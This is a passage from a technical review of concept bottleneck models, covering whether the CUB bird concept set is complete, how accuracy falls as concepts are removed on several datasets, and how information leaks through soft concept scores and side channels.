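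The researchers also looked for tiny changes to an image that would alter a bottleneck model's predicted class without altering any predicted concept. They found such changes for 35.5% of correctly classified test images with five concepts and 10 classes, and for 26.6% with nine concepts and 21 classes. The label predictor receives only the soft concept scores, so these changes must have shifted the scores without changing which concepts were predicted to be present. In those cases, the list of present and absent concepts did not determine the model's answer.

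## Is the concept set of the standard bird benchmark complete?

Researchers disagree about whether the 112 concepts of CUB are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CUB in 2022 as their example of a real task with complete concept annotations. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) also treat it as complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls it complete "by construction" in a fourth paper. He is an author of all four, so they are not independent opinions. Saralajew and colleagues, however, call CUB concept-incomplete in an audit from October 2026.

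Both sides use the same photographs and 112 concepts, but they reach different answers because they use different labels for whether a concept is present in a photograph.

### Class-level labels

In the original dataset, one crowdworker annotated each photograph. These workers were not bird experts and sometimes chose different words for the same feature. Koh and colleagues mention species whose belly some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown.

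To reduce this noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked "black wing" in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "black wing". The vote replaced the original per-image labels with class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. They dropped any attribute present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

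Suppose a species has red males and brown females, and 35 of its 59 photographs show males. After the vote, all 59 photographs have the label "red breast", including the 24 that show a brown bird.

Koh and colleagues introduced the vote to remove noise and acknowledged exceptions due to hidden body parts, sex and age. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* gives another reason for keeping the vote, which is to make the annotations "truly complete" for the task.

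The vote has this effect because it gives each species its own list of 112 values. A lookup table with 200 rows, one per species, can then convert the true concepts into the right label every time, so the concept-only ceiling is 100%. Knowing the concepts leaves no uncertainty about the species, so H(Y | C) = 0 and therefore I(Y; X | C) = 0.

A linear label predictor can also reach this ceiling. If concepts are coded as +1 for present and −1 for absent, the predictor can use each species' own list as the weights for that species. A species' score is then the number of concepts that match its list minus the number that do not. The correct species scores 112, and every other species scores less.

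### How many concepts do 200 species need?

A set of k binary concepts allows 2^k possible lists of values. Seven concepts allow only 128 lists and eight allow 256, so distinguishing 200 species requires at least eight concepts, compared with the 112 in use.

The ceiling for a shorter concept set is easy to calculate if the labels are class-level and the species are equally common. When several species share a list, a rule can be right about only one of them, so

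ceiling = number of different lists / number of species.

Seven concepts could support at most 128 / 200 = 64%.

Eight real attributes would almost certainly not be enough to identify the species, because each would have to divide them nearly in half. Koh and colleagues report that absent values outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average. A concept present in one species in ten supplies at most 0.47 bits of information. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, so at least 17 such concepts are necessary, and more if they overlap. Many of the 112 concepts could still be redundant.

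The count also can't show that a smaller set is incomplete. Marcou and colleagues use a version of the benchmark called CUB-Incomplete, which keeps 22 of the concepts. Those 22 concepts could form about four million lists, and under class-level labels this set is incomplete only if some species share a list.

Eight binary concepts are enough to identify all 200 species if the concepts don't have to describe birds. The species can be numbered from 1 to 200 and each number written in binary, so that species 77 becomes 01001101. If each digit is treated as a concept, the set is complete by the formal definition, although nobody could see any of these concepts in a photograph. Class-level completeness shows that the concept lists identify the species, which arbitrary codes can also do.

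### What annotators saw in each photograph

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the per-image labels for the same 112 concepts. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so about 20 of the 112 values differ for a typical photograph.

Annotators' uncertainty does not explain most of the disagreement. The workers rated their certainty about each concept from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). Keeping only the definite ratings discards about 45% of the pairs and raises agreement only to about 84%. The 82% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a list that marked every concept absent would also agree with the annotators on most pairs.

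The audit identifies three causes of disagreement:

- The photograph may not show the relevant body part. A species list can include a leg colour even when the legs are hidden.
- The majority vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females.
- The annotators made mistakes. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker also marked body and tail concepts.

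In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator marked a concept as present but it was absent in the species list. Hidden body parts would produce the opposite pattern, so they can't be the main cause.

These differences matter when people have to check concepts by eye. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a user study in which participants saw six concepts for telling Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The researchers kept only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird, so that participants could verify all the concepts. Similarly, when Koh and colleagues simulated interventions, they used the dataset's visibility records to avoid correcting concepts that a photograph does not show. They still called their results optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of a species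 have the same concept values.

A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would have a concept accuracy of only about 82% against the class-level labels, while the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%. A model can reach such a score by recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes, whether or not they are visible.

Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in a concept embedding model. They rounded its concept scores to present or absent and compared them with the concept lists for the 200 species. On average, the closest list differed in only about four concepts, and it belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs. The model's concept accuracy was 94.9% against the class-level labels it was trained on, but 81.2% against the annotators' labels for the same concepts.

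### Naming the species from the per-image labels

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much the per-image labels reveal about the species by training classifiers on the 112 true values without the image. They tried logistic regression, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The neural network did best, reaching the 37.5% mentioned earlier. Keeping only the most certain annotations made the results worse, because the others also contained useful information.

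An accuracy of 37.5% is 75 times the chance level of 0.5%, so the annotations are informative. For comparison with models that receive the photographs, the audit trained a standard joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model with each kind of label:

| | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy from the true concepts | 100% | 37.5% |
| Standard bottleneck, concept accuracy | 94.8% | 80.2% |
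| Standard bottleneck, species accuracy | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Concept embedding, concept accuracy | 94.9% | 79.8% |
| Concept embedding, species accuracy | 76.9% | 67.5% |

The figure for class-level labels in the first row follows from the lookup table. With per-image labels, both models are less accurate than with class-level labels, but they still beat the best classifier on the true concepts by 20 to 30 points. They must therefore get some of their information about the species from something other than the recorded concept values. This extra information may reach the label predictor through the concept scores or, in the concept embedding model, by bypassing them.

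### Limiting how much of the bird a concept can use

A concept such as "yellow wing" describes one part of a bird, but an ordinary image network computes every concept score from most or all of the photograph. The network can therefore predict wing colour from the head or the background. To measure how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual network, ResNet50, with BagNets, in which each feature depends only on a small square patch of the image.

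The researchers first trained each network to predict the class-level concepts, but not the species. The score for each concept was the best match found anywhere in the image. They then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

| Network | Area each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
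| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 × 224 pixels, so the largest patch covers about 2% of the area. Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet-33 lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from a wider view of the bird or its surroundings.

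Some of that wider view is legitimate evidence. A small patch may not show a bird's shape or a pattern that covers several parts, and concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy. The networks also differ in more than patch size, so Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the experiment as an exact causal measurement.

They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% from the true per-image concepts. This match is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different labels. When they trained the same BagNet-33 model on per-image labels, its scores gave only 25% accuracy. The result also depends on patch size, as the smaller patches show. They chose 33 pixels because it was the smallest size at which the model still predicted the concepts reliably.

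Even with small patches, a concept's score can also come from the wrong part of the bird. Each BagNet-33 score comes from a single patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch was near the body part named in the concept. With class-level labels, it was for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, compared with 59% and 46% with per-image labels. Every photograph of a species has the same class-level labels, so a distinctive head is enough to predict the colour of the belly or tail. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because birds with the same kind of head can have different labels.

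### Is 37.5% a ceiling?

Because the annotations are noisy and binary, Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a reference band rather than a strict upper limit. Each photograph had only one annotator, so mistakes went uncorrected. Two birds may both be labelled "yellow breast" when one is pale lemon and the other deep gold, and an image network can use that difference.

The classifiers may fall short of the best possible rule. The standard split has 4,796 training photographs, or about 24 per species, which is few for learning how 112 noisy values vary. The audit found only small differences between the three kinds of classifier, but a shortage of examples could lower the accuracy of all three.

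Even with these reservations, the existing per-image labels are almost certainly incomplete. A complete set must support at least as much accuracy as the photographs do, and the black-box baseline of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5%. The highest accuracy the labels can support would therefore have to be at least 45 points above the best result in the audit, and the reservations are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The same 112 concepts might still support much higher accuracy if several experts labelled each photograph.

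### One vocabulary, two answers

The two kinds of labels lead to opposite explanations of the 2.4-point gap between Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck model and their black-box baseline. The table splits that gap as before, with the label-predictor and concept-score terms combined. The per-image column is approximate because it uses 37.5% as the ceiling.

| | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
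|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Concept-only ceiling | 100% | about 37.5% |
| Joint bottleneck model | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Concept-set term | −17.5 | about 45 |
| Other two terms combined | 19.9 | about −42.6 |
| Accuracy gap | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The dataset's completeness score is 1 with class-level labels and about 0.37 with per-image labels. The concepts contain more than enough information when they are labeled by class, and the model loses accuracy because it can't predict all of them from the photograph. They contain far too little when each image is labeled separately, and information from elsewhere makes up nearly all of the shortfall.

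Each answer fits a different use of the model. Class-level labels are like a field guide's entry for a species, and anyone who could supply all 112 values from that entry would already know which bird it was. Per-image labels are closer to what a birdwatcher can report from a single photograph. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept set as incomplete when H(Y | C) is above zero. By this definition too, CUB's concept set is complete with class-level labels but incomplete with per-image labels. Completeness therefore depends on how the concepts are labelled as well as on which concepts are included.

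## How fast does accuracy fall as concepts are removed from real datasets?

With class-level labels, the 112 concepts in CUB are enough to identify every species, so researchers can start from a complete list and measure how accuracy changes as they remove concepts. One kind of bottleneck model drops from about 70% accuracy to 48% when it keeps only 22 concepts, while other models lose almost nothing after a similar cut. Much of this difference comes from the models, but some comes from how each experiment removes concepts.

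### Choices that shape a removal curve

Researchers can remove a concept by masking it or by retraining. Masking keeps the trained model but gives its label predictor a fixed value for that concept, such as "absent", for every image. Retraining produces a new model that is trained without the concept.

Masking and retraining can give very different results, because masking measures how much a particular model relies on a concept, while retraining measures how well a model can do without it. In the reptile example, a label predictor trained with all three concepts can predict "reptile" whenever an animal has scales. If researchers then mask "scales" as absent, it predicts "not a reptile" for all 100 photographs and labels 60 correctly. A predictor trained without "scales" learns to predict "reptile" for every animal without fur and labels 80 correctly, which is the concept-only ceiling.

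If a curve covers ten list sizes with five subsets each, retraining takes 50 runs per model. In joint training, a shorter list can also shift the balance between the concept and label losses. If the objective sums the concept losses, going from 112 concepts to 28 cuts their total to about a quarter. The label loss then has more influence on the concept scores unless researchers raise λ, the weight on the concept loss.

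Another choice is whether to remove single concepts or whole groups. The 112 concepts of CUB form 28 groups, such as the wing colours. Suppose a group has four colours and every bird has exactly one of them. Removing "black wing" loses no information, because a bird with none of the other three colours must have black wings, but removing all four colours loses up to 2 bits. Real birds can have several wing colours, or one that is not on the list, but the concepts in a group still help to predict one another.

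Removing single concepts is therefore milder than removing whole groups, even when the same number of concepts remains. If each of the 28 groups had four concepts, a random selection of 28 concepts would include at least one from about 19 groups. Keeping 28 concepts as whole groups would cover only seven groups.

How fast accuracy falls also depends on the order of removal, as the toy tasks showed. Removing concepts at random estimates the typical loss. Removing the least important concepts first gives a flatter curve, because the most useful ones stay until the end. A greedy search judges each concept by what it adds to those already chosen, so it is less likely to keep two concepts that carry the same information.

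Random removal also requires averaging accuracy over several subsets. There are about 2 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 28 concepts from 112, and some subsets give higher accuracy than others. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points across subsets, the average of five subsets would still have a standard error of 1.8 points.

### Random subsets of the bird concepts

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed individual concepts from CUB at random and retrained each model on the remaining concepts, using the same architecture and training settings as for the full set. They drew five subsets of each size, and each point on their curves is the average over those five.

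The experiment compared four kinds of model. Two were ordinary joint bottlenecks, one with hard scores and one with soft scores. The other two had extra capacity. The concept embedding model used 16 numbers per concept, and the hybrid model had a side channel of unnamed units next to the concept scores. Both ordinary bottlenecks lost accuracy as concepts were removed, whereas the two models with extra capacity lost little accuracy.

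In a separate experiment, the same team trained the two larger models on a random 28 concepts:

| | All 112 concepts | 28 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Hybrid | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 67.1% | – |
| Soft bottleneck | 73.0% | – |
| Black-box baseline | 73.4% | 73.4% |

The black box uses no concepts, so its accuracy is the same in both columns. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell only 0.3 points when three-quarters of its concepts were removed. The hybrid model seems to have improved by more than six points, but its results with the full list varied widely (95% confidence interval of 64.3% to 77.7%), so the improvement may be due to chance.

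These flat curves are weak evidence about the concept list, because the hybrid model with 28 concepts still had 420 unnamed units that could carry information about the species from the photograph to the label predictor. Measuring how much the missing concepts matter requires models without such units.

Espinosa Zarlenga did this in 2026 with soft bottlenecks trained in each of the three ways described in the first section. Independently trained models lost the most accuracy as the number of concepts fell, because their label predictor never learns to use leaked information. A removal curve for a jointly trained model can therefore understate how much information the concept list has lost.

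### CUB-Incomplete: seven groups out of 28

Many recent experiments measure accuracy on a single shortened list of concepts instead of plotting a whole curve. CUB-Incomplete keeps seven randomly chosen concept groups out of 28, leaving 22 concepts. On this benchmark, an independently trained bottleneck scored 47.6% in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments. A hybrid model scored 73.3% with 500 unnamed units and an extra training loss that rewards predicting the correct label after every concept has been corrected.

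The gap between 47.6% and the 76.0% that Koh and colleagues reported for independent training on all 112 concepts can't be attributed to the concept lists alone, because the two studies also used different image networks and training settings. Marcou and colleagues provide a fair comparison in their October 2026 paper on a residual stochastic bottleneck, which tests the same model with both lists.

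The comparison also includes AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It has 85 concepts, and all photographs of the same kind of animal share the same concept values, so the full set of concepts is complete. AwA2-Incomplete keeps nine concepts.

| | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
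| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic bottleneck | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The hard bottleneck loses 21.8 points on CUB and 24.1 on AwA2. Its 47.9% on CUB-Incomplete almost matches the 47.6% for independent training.

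The stochastic bottleneck is hardly more accurate. It models correlations between concepts, so correcting "black breast" can also update "black underparts". This helps when a person corrects a listed concept, but correlations among 22 concepts cannot recover information found only in the other 90.

The residual version adds 20 unnamed variables and also models their correlations with the concepts. Its accuracy falls by 3.6 points on CUB and 1.0 on AwA2. When Marcou and colleagues trained it without the extra loss term for corrected concepts, it scored 64.4% on CUB-Incomplete and 91.9% on AwA2-Incomplete. The unnamed variables therefore account for most of its advantage over the hard bottleneck.

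The black box receives no concepts, so removing them cannot lower its accuracy, yet it lost 3.8 points on CUB. The standard deviations over three training runs were below half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Something else must have differed between the two settings, perhaps the size of the network. The same difference could account for part of the concept embedding model's 5.7-point loss on CUB, but it could hardly explain the hard bottleneck's 21.8-point loss.

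Each shortened list is also a single random draw. The standard deviations describe repeated training with the same 22 or nine concepts, and another draw could give a noticeably different result. Espinosa Zarlenga urges researchers to report how their models perform at different degrees of incompleteness, which requires more than one shortened list.

### Shared lists and uncorrected errors

With class-level labels, the classifier on true concepts makes errors when species share a concept list. By the earlier formula, its 84.9% accuracy with 22 concepts implies that the 200 species still have about 170 different lists, or more if training fell short of the highest accuracy those concepts allow.

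Shared lists account for about 15 of the 21.8 points that the hard bottleneck lost on CUB, and the concept scores account for the other 6.7. On AwA2, shared lists account for almost the whole loss, since the classifier on true concepts lost 23.8 points and the bottleneck lost 24.1.

The encoder detected individual concepts almost as well with the short list as with the full one. Marcou and colleagues measure detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random photograph with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. For the hard bottleneck on CUB, this was 97.8% with the full list and 97.0% with the short one. A shorter list can lower accuracy further because fewer concepts remain to compensate for an error.

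Suppose two species differ in ten of the 112 concepts, and the encoder gets each concept wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that picks the species whose concept list is closer to the encoder's output, and guesses when there is a tie, confuses the two less than once in 100,000 photographs. If only two of the ten concepts remain, the rule confuses the species 3% of the time. Their lists still differ, so the concept-only ceiling is unchanged, but a single error now produces a tie. Real errors tend to occur together, as in the Sudoku task, so extra concepts help less in practice.

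Redundant concepts can thus be useful even when the true values of the other concepts imply them. Removing them lowers accuracy only slightly when the encoder is very reliable. This may be why the extra loss is only 0.3 points on AwA2, where the ROC-AUC was above 99% with both lists.

The same figures can be split into the parts of the accuracy gap. The concept-set and label-predictor terms appear together here, because both depend on the true concepts:

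| | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2-Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Black box minus classifier on true concepts | −20.1 | 16.3 |
| Classifier on true concepts minus hard bottleneck | 37.0 | 8.0 |
| Accuracy gap | 16.9 | 24.3 |

On AwA2-Incomplete, the main limit on accuracy is having only nine concepts. Even knowing all their values would not be enough to match the black box. On CUB-Incomplete, knowing all 22 values could beat the black box by 20 points. The model falls short there because it can't predict those values reliably enough from the photographs, and the other 90 concepts that used to compensate have been removed. The 20-point advantage also depends on class-level labels, which may describe features that a particular photograph does not show.

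### Why a curve can be flat at first and steep later

The ceiling can stay high through many removals and then collapse. A simple model shows why. Suppose there are 200 species and any two of them agree on a given concept 70% of the time, independently of the other concepts. The chance that they agree on all n concepts is 0.7ⁿ, so each species shares its list with an average of 199 × 0.7ⁿ others:

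| Concepts kept | Average number of other species with the same list |
|---|---|
| 112 | practically 0 |
| 28 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.6 |

In this model, removing the first 84 concepts hardly affects the accuracy ceiling, because almost every species still has its own list of concepts. The ceiling falls steeply once shared lists are common. With 22 concepts, the list still identifies most species. With 15, each species shares its list with about one other on average, and with ten, a typical species is in a group of six or seven that share the same list.

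Real concepts are correlated, so classes end up with identical concept values after fewer removals than they would if the concepts were independent. The 22 concepts in CUB-Incomplete come from only seven groups, and with them about 15% of the true-concept accuracy is already lost. Choosing 22 concepts from more groups would probably preserve more accuracy. If CUB had started with 22 well-chosen concepts instead of 112, accuracy might have fallen steeply from the first removal.

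A trained model's accuracy can start falling while the ceiling is still flat, because removing concepts first weakens the model's protection against errors in the predicted concepts. Only a curve based on true concepts, rather than predicted ones, therefore shows directly when the list becomes incomplete.

### Faces with two attributes withheld

CelebA is a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, each annotated with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight attributes that were closest to being present in half the photographs. They defined the label as the combination of all eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256 classes, but provided only six as concepts, so researchers know exactly which two are missing.

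If the withheld attributes were balanced and independent of everything else, knowing the six concepts would leave four equally likely labels. The concept-only ceiling would be 25%. A black-box network has no such limit, so one might expect a large accuracy gap. The results were:

| | Accuracy | Gap to the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 24.2% | 2.6 points |
| Soft bottleneck | 25.1% | 1.7 points |
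| Black-box baseline | 26.8% | – |
| Hybrid | 30.2% | −3.4 points |
| Concept embedding | 30.6% | −3.8 points |

The gap is small because the black box does badly too. A prediction counts as correct only if all eight attributes are right, and the task was hard to learn. The team kept one in every 12 photographs, about 16,900 in all, and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. Training used 70% of these, an average of only about 46 photographs per class. A network that recognised the withheld attributes better would widen the gap even with the same concept list.

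The 25% ceiling is probably too low. To score 24.2% under it, the hard bottleneck would have to get all six concepts right on 97% of the faces, which would be surprising when the black box gets all eight attributes right on only 26.8%. Facial attributes often occur together, even when they are chosen to be balanced, so the six listed ones may help to predict the other two.

For example, if the best guess from the six concepts got the withheld pair right half the time, the ceiling would be 50%. The hard bottleneck would then need to get all six concepts right on only 48% of the faces. Joint training may also have shifted the concept scores to help predict the label. Because CelebA records all eight attributes, researchers could calculate the ceiling by counting the faces that have the most common label for each of the 64 combinations of the six concepts.

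The experiment also doesn't test the models with all eight concepts. It measures the accuracy gap with an incomplete list, but not how much removing two concepts lowers accuracy.

### Machine-made vocabularies

A concept list supplied by a language model or an algorithm can contain thousands of entries. Two systems from 2026 shorten such lists in different ways.

*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck model that learns new classes in phases without keeping the old training images. In each phase, GPT-3 suggests concepts for the new classes, and a filter compares the text of each suggestion with existing concepts and class names, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical meanings. The filter rejects suggestions that score above 0.9 against an existing concept, to remove near-duplicates. It also rejects those that score above 0.85 against a class name,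 because a concept that merely names the class would make the bottleneck pointless.

The label predictor is also sparse. A penalty during training sets most weights to zero, leaving each class with 35 to 55 nonzero weights, or 1% to 5% of the total, depending on the dataset. Each class therefore uses at most 5% of the vocabulary, but different classes use different concepts, so the predictor as a whole may use much more. With 100 classes and 50 weights each, it could use up to 5,000 concepts. Sparse weights make each prediction easier to inspect, but measuring how many concepts the whole task needs requires a removal experiment.

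Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, reduce the vocabulary itself. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any one image. Each number is an unnamed candidate concept. The method then chooses concepts one at a time using a "teacher", usually a small black-box classifier trained on the same image features.

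Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, and calculate the remaining error.
2. Find the images with the largest error, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck model.
3. Make a shortlist of candidate concepts that are active in those parts.
4. Add the candidate that best matches the remaining error, and retrain the label predictor.

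This is a greedy order, since each choice depends on the concepts already in the list. For Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, the 11th round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped to recognise chainsaws. The 15th added one for small spheres, which helped to recognise golf balls.

After the selection, Stammer and colleagues train the label predictor to work with a shortened list of concepts. They use nested dropout, which draws a random number l at each training step, keeps the first l concepts in the order of selection, and sets the rest to zero. With K concepts in total, the concept in position j is kept in a share (K − j + 1)/K of the steps. If K is 100, the first concept is kept in every step, the 50th in 51% and the last in 1%. The predictor therefore learns to rely on early concepts and to use later ones for refinement.

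Nested dropout combines the two methods of removal. Researchers mask concepts at test time, but the model has already been trained with the same masks, so they can trace a whole removal curve with one model. On Imagenette and two selections of ImageNet classes (ten dog breeds, and 20 kinds of animals and machines), 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's accuracy with the full list. For a model that scores 80% with its full list, that threshold would be 72%.

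ISIC-7, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven classes, needed 135 concepts to reach the same mark and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. ISIC-7 has fewer classes than the datasets that needed 27 or fewer concepts, so the number of classes is a poor guide to the number of concepts needed.

These curves are for well-chosen lists of concepts, and a random list of the same length would be less accurate. Selecting at random instead raised the average number of concepts over the six image datasets from 145 to 231 and left the models 2.1 points below the teacher instead of 0.4. Keeping the 27 best concepts out of thousands is therefore a much easier test than keeping a random 22 of the 112 bird concepts.

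Some images need far fewer concepts than others. If the model adds concepts in order and stops once it is confident enough, it can recognise one photograph of a gorilla with 90% confidence from two active concepts and one of a boxer dog from three. A photograph of a polar bear needed 14 active concepts to reach 95% confidence. An average removal curve can hide such differences, because removing concepts may make a few images impossible to classify without affecting most of the others.

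### Removal in text classifiers

Stammer and colleagues applied the same method to text, using activations from the language model Gemma. One task was to sort news articles by topic (AG News), and the other was to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract (PubMed-20k). They compared the selected concepts with a linear classifier that could use every active candidate:

| Task and teacher | Active candidates | Accuracy with all of them | Selected concepts | Accuracy with the selection |
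|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained teacher | 31,477 | 90.4% | 94 | 90.4% |
| Medical, trained teacher | 25,893 | 73.6% | 100 | 76.0% |
| News, untrained teacher | 9,710 | 88.3% | 30 | 70.5% |
| Medical, untrained teacher | 7,853 | 70.9% | 23 | 43.8% |

With a trained teacher, discarding more than 99% of the candidates did not lower accuracy on the news task, and accuracy on the medical task was 2.4 points higher. Such a large pool probably contains many versions of the same feature, which would keep accuracy flat as concepts are removed. A classifier with nearly 26,000 inputs can also learn accidental patterns from its training data, so removing concepts could raise accuracy.

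The untrained teacher is a language model that names the category directly, without training on the task. With this teacher, the short lists were 18 and 27 points less accurate than the full pools. These gaps do not prove that the two tasks need more than 30 concepts, because the method searches for concepts that explain the teacher's answers, and the teacher was only about 70% accurate on the news articles and 28% on the medical sentences. The search can stop once the bottleneck model matches the teacher, even if the pool still contains concepts that would improve accuracy on the true labels.

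## Why can a model stay accurate after concepts are removed?

A concept removed from the list is still in the photograph. If the label predictor can get the same information by another route, accuracy barely falls, as happened with the concept embedding and hybrid models in the previous section. The information can be carried by the exact values of the remaining concept scores, by unnamed units beside them, or by vectors that replace single scores. Researchers disagree about whether to block these routes, because doing so can lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

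### What a soft score can hold

Mahinpei and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to show how much information a soft score can contain. The label was whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left every 4 and 5 out of the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and their true values could support only 50% accuracy. They first trained the encoder without the labels. A label predictor then trained on the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time.

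The encoder always predicted "no", but its confidence depended on the shape of the digit. The scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction along which the images vary. That direction alone is enough to tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

Even meaningless concepts can carry information about the images. When Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by cutting the space of images in two at random, the soft scores again captured much of how the images differ, and they captured more as the number of concepts grew. Even hard scores for a modest number of random cuts contained more information than one might expect, because ten yes-or-no cuts can divide the images into as many as 1,024 regions.

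On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues traced part of the extra information to the overall scale of the scores. An ordinary bottleneck computes a concept score by multiplying the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle measures how well the image matches the concept, while a longer feature vector makes every score more extreme. In one model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Part of that drop may have occurred because fixed lengths also confine the scores to a narrow range, which could make the label predictor harder to train.

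Joint training adds even more label information to the concept scores. The same team added a species loss to BagNet-33, the network from the audit whose features each depend on a small image patch. A linear classifier using the concept scores then predicted the species correctly 55% of the time, up from 43%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### Two concepts that carry a third

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out a concept that matters. They drew three hidden numbers, x, y and z, independently from a normal distribution and computed seven input features from them. Each concept indicates whether one of the three numbers is positive, and the label is "yes" when at least two of the numbers are positive, which is the majority rule from the toy tasks.

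One model had concepts for x and y only. Predictions from the true values of those two concepts can reach an ROC-AUC of 0.875 for the label, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Its scores for x and y each also predicted whether z is positive, with an AUC of about 0.75. Since the three numbers are independent, a score that contained information only about its own concept would have an AUC of 0.5.

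An AUC of 0.75 may look like a partial leak, but it is compatible with a complete one. Suppose each score takes one of four values (these numbers are invented):

| | z positive | z negative |
|---|---|---|
| The score's own concept present | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The score's own concept absent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Every score rounds to the correct value of its own concept. Yet a rule that adds the two scores and answers "yes" when the sum is above 1 is right in all eight cases. If x is positive and y is negative, the sum is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 when z is positive and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 when z is negative. Ranking cases by either score alone gives an AUC of exactly 0.75 for z, because the only mistake is placing 0.6 above 0.4.

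A third model had an extra, unnamed unit that could have learned the missing concept z, but this did not solve the problem. Across repeated runs, the unit predicted z with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, so it did not learn z consistently. It sometimes also contained information about x and y.

Concept representations can be uncorrelated and still contain information about one another. Mahinpei and colleagues used concept whitening, which decorrelates the representations during training, and could still predict each concept from the representations of the others. Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square, even though the number determines the square.

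### Leakage in bits

Espinosa Zarlenga gives formal definitions for two kinds of leakage. Let C_i be the true value of concept i and Ĉ_i its representation in the model, which may be a score or a vector. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than the true value does:

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).

Task leakage is the same comparison for the label:

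I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

The invented scores above are an example of both. The true value of x gives 0 bits of information about z, while the score for x gives 1 bit. The score also gives more information about the label than the true value does, 0.5 bits compared with 0.19, because it reveals both x and z.

Both inequalities compare amounts of information, so they can miss leakage. If an encoder detects its own concept poorly but picks up other clues to the label, the loss and the gain can cancel, and I(Ĉ_i; Y) may be no higher than I(C_i; Y). These quantities are also hard to estimate when a representation consists of many continuous numbers.

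### Side channels

A model with a side channel predicts f(ĉ, ψ(x)) instead of f(ĉ), where ψ(x) stands for the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga treats ψ(x) as a part of the representation that all the concepts share, so the same two definitions also apply to side channels.

A large side channel can supply nearly everything the label predictor needs, so the concept scores may have little influence. In experiments by Marcou and colleagues on CUB-Incomplete, correcting the concepts improved the accuracy of a model with a side channel of 20 unnamed variables, but made almost no difference when the side channel had 500 variables and the training was the same.

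In most designs, a correction also leaves the side channel as it was. The model of Marcou and colleagues updates the unnamed variables as well. It treats concept scores and unnamed variables as jointly Gaussian, and when a person changes a concept's score, each unnamed variable moves by

(covariance with the concept / variance of the concept) × change in the score.

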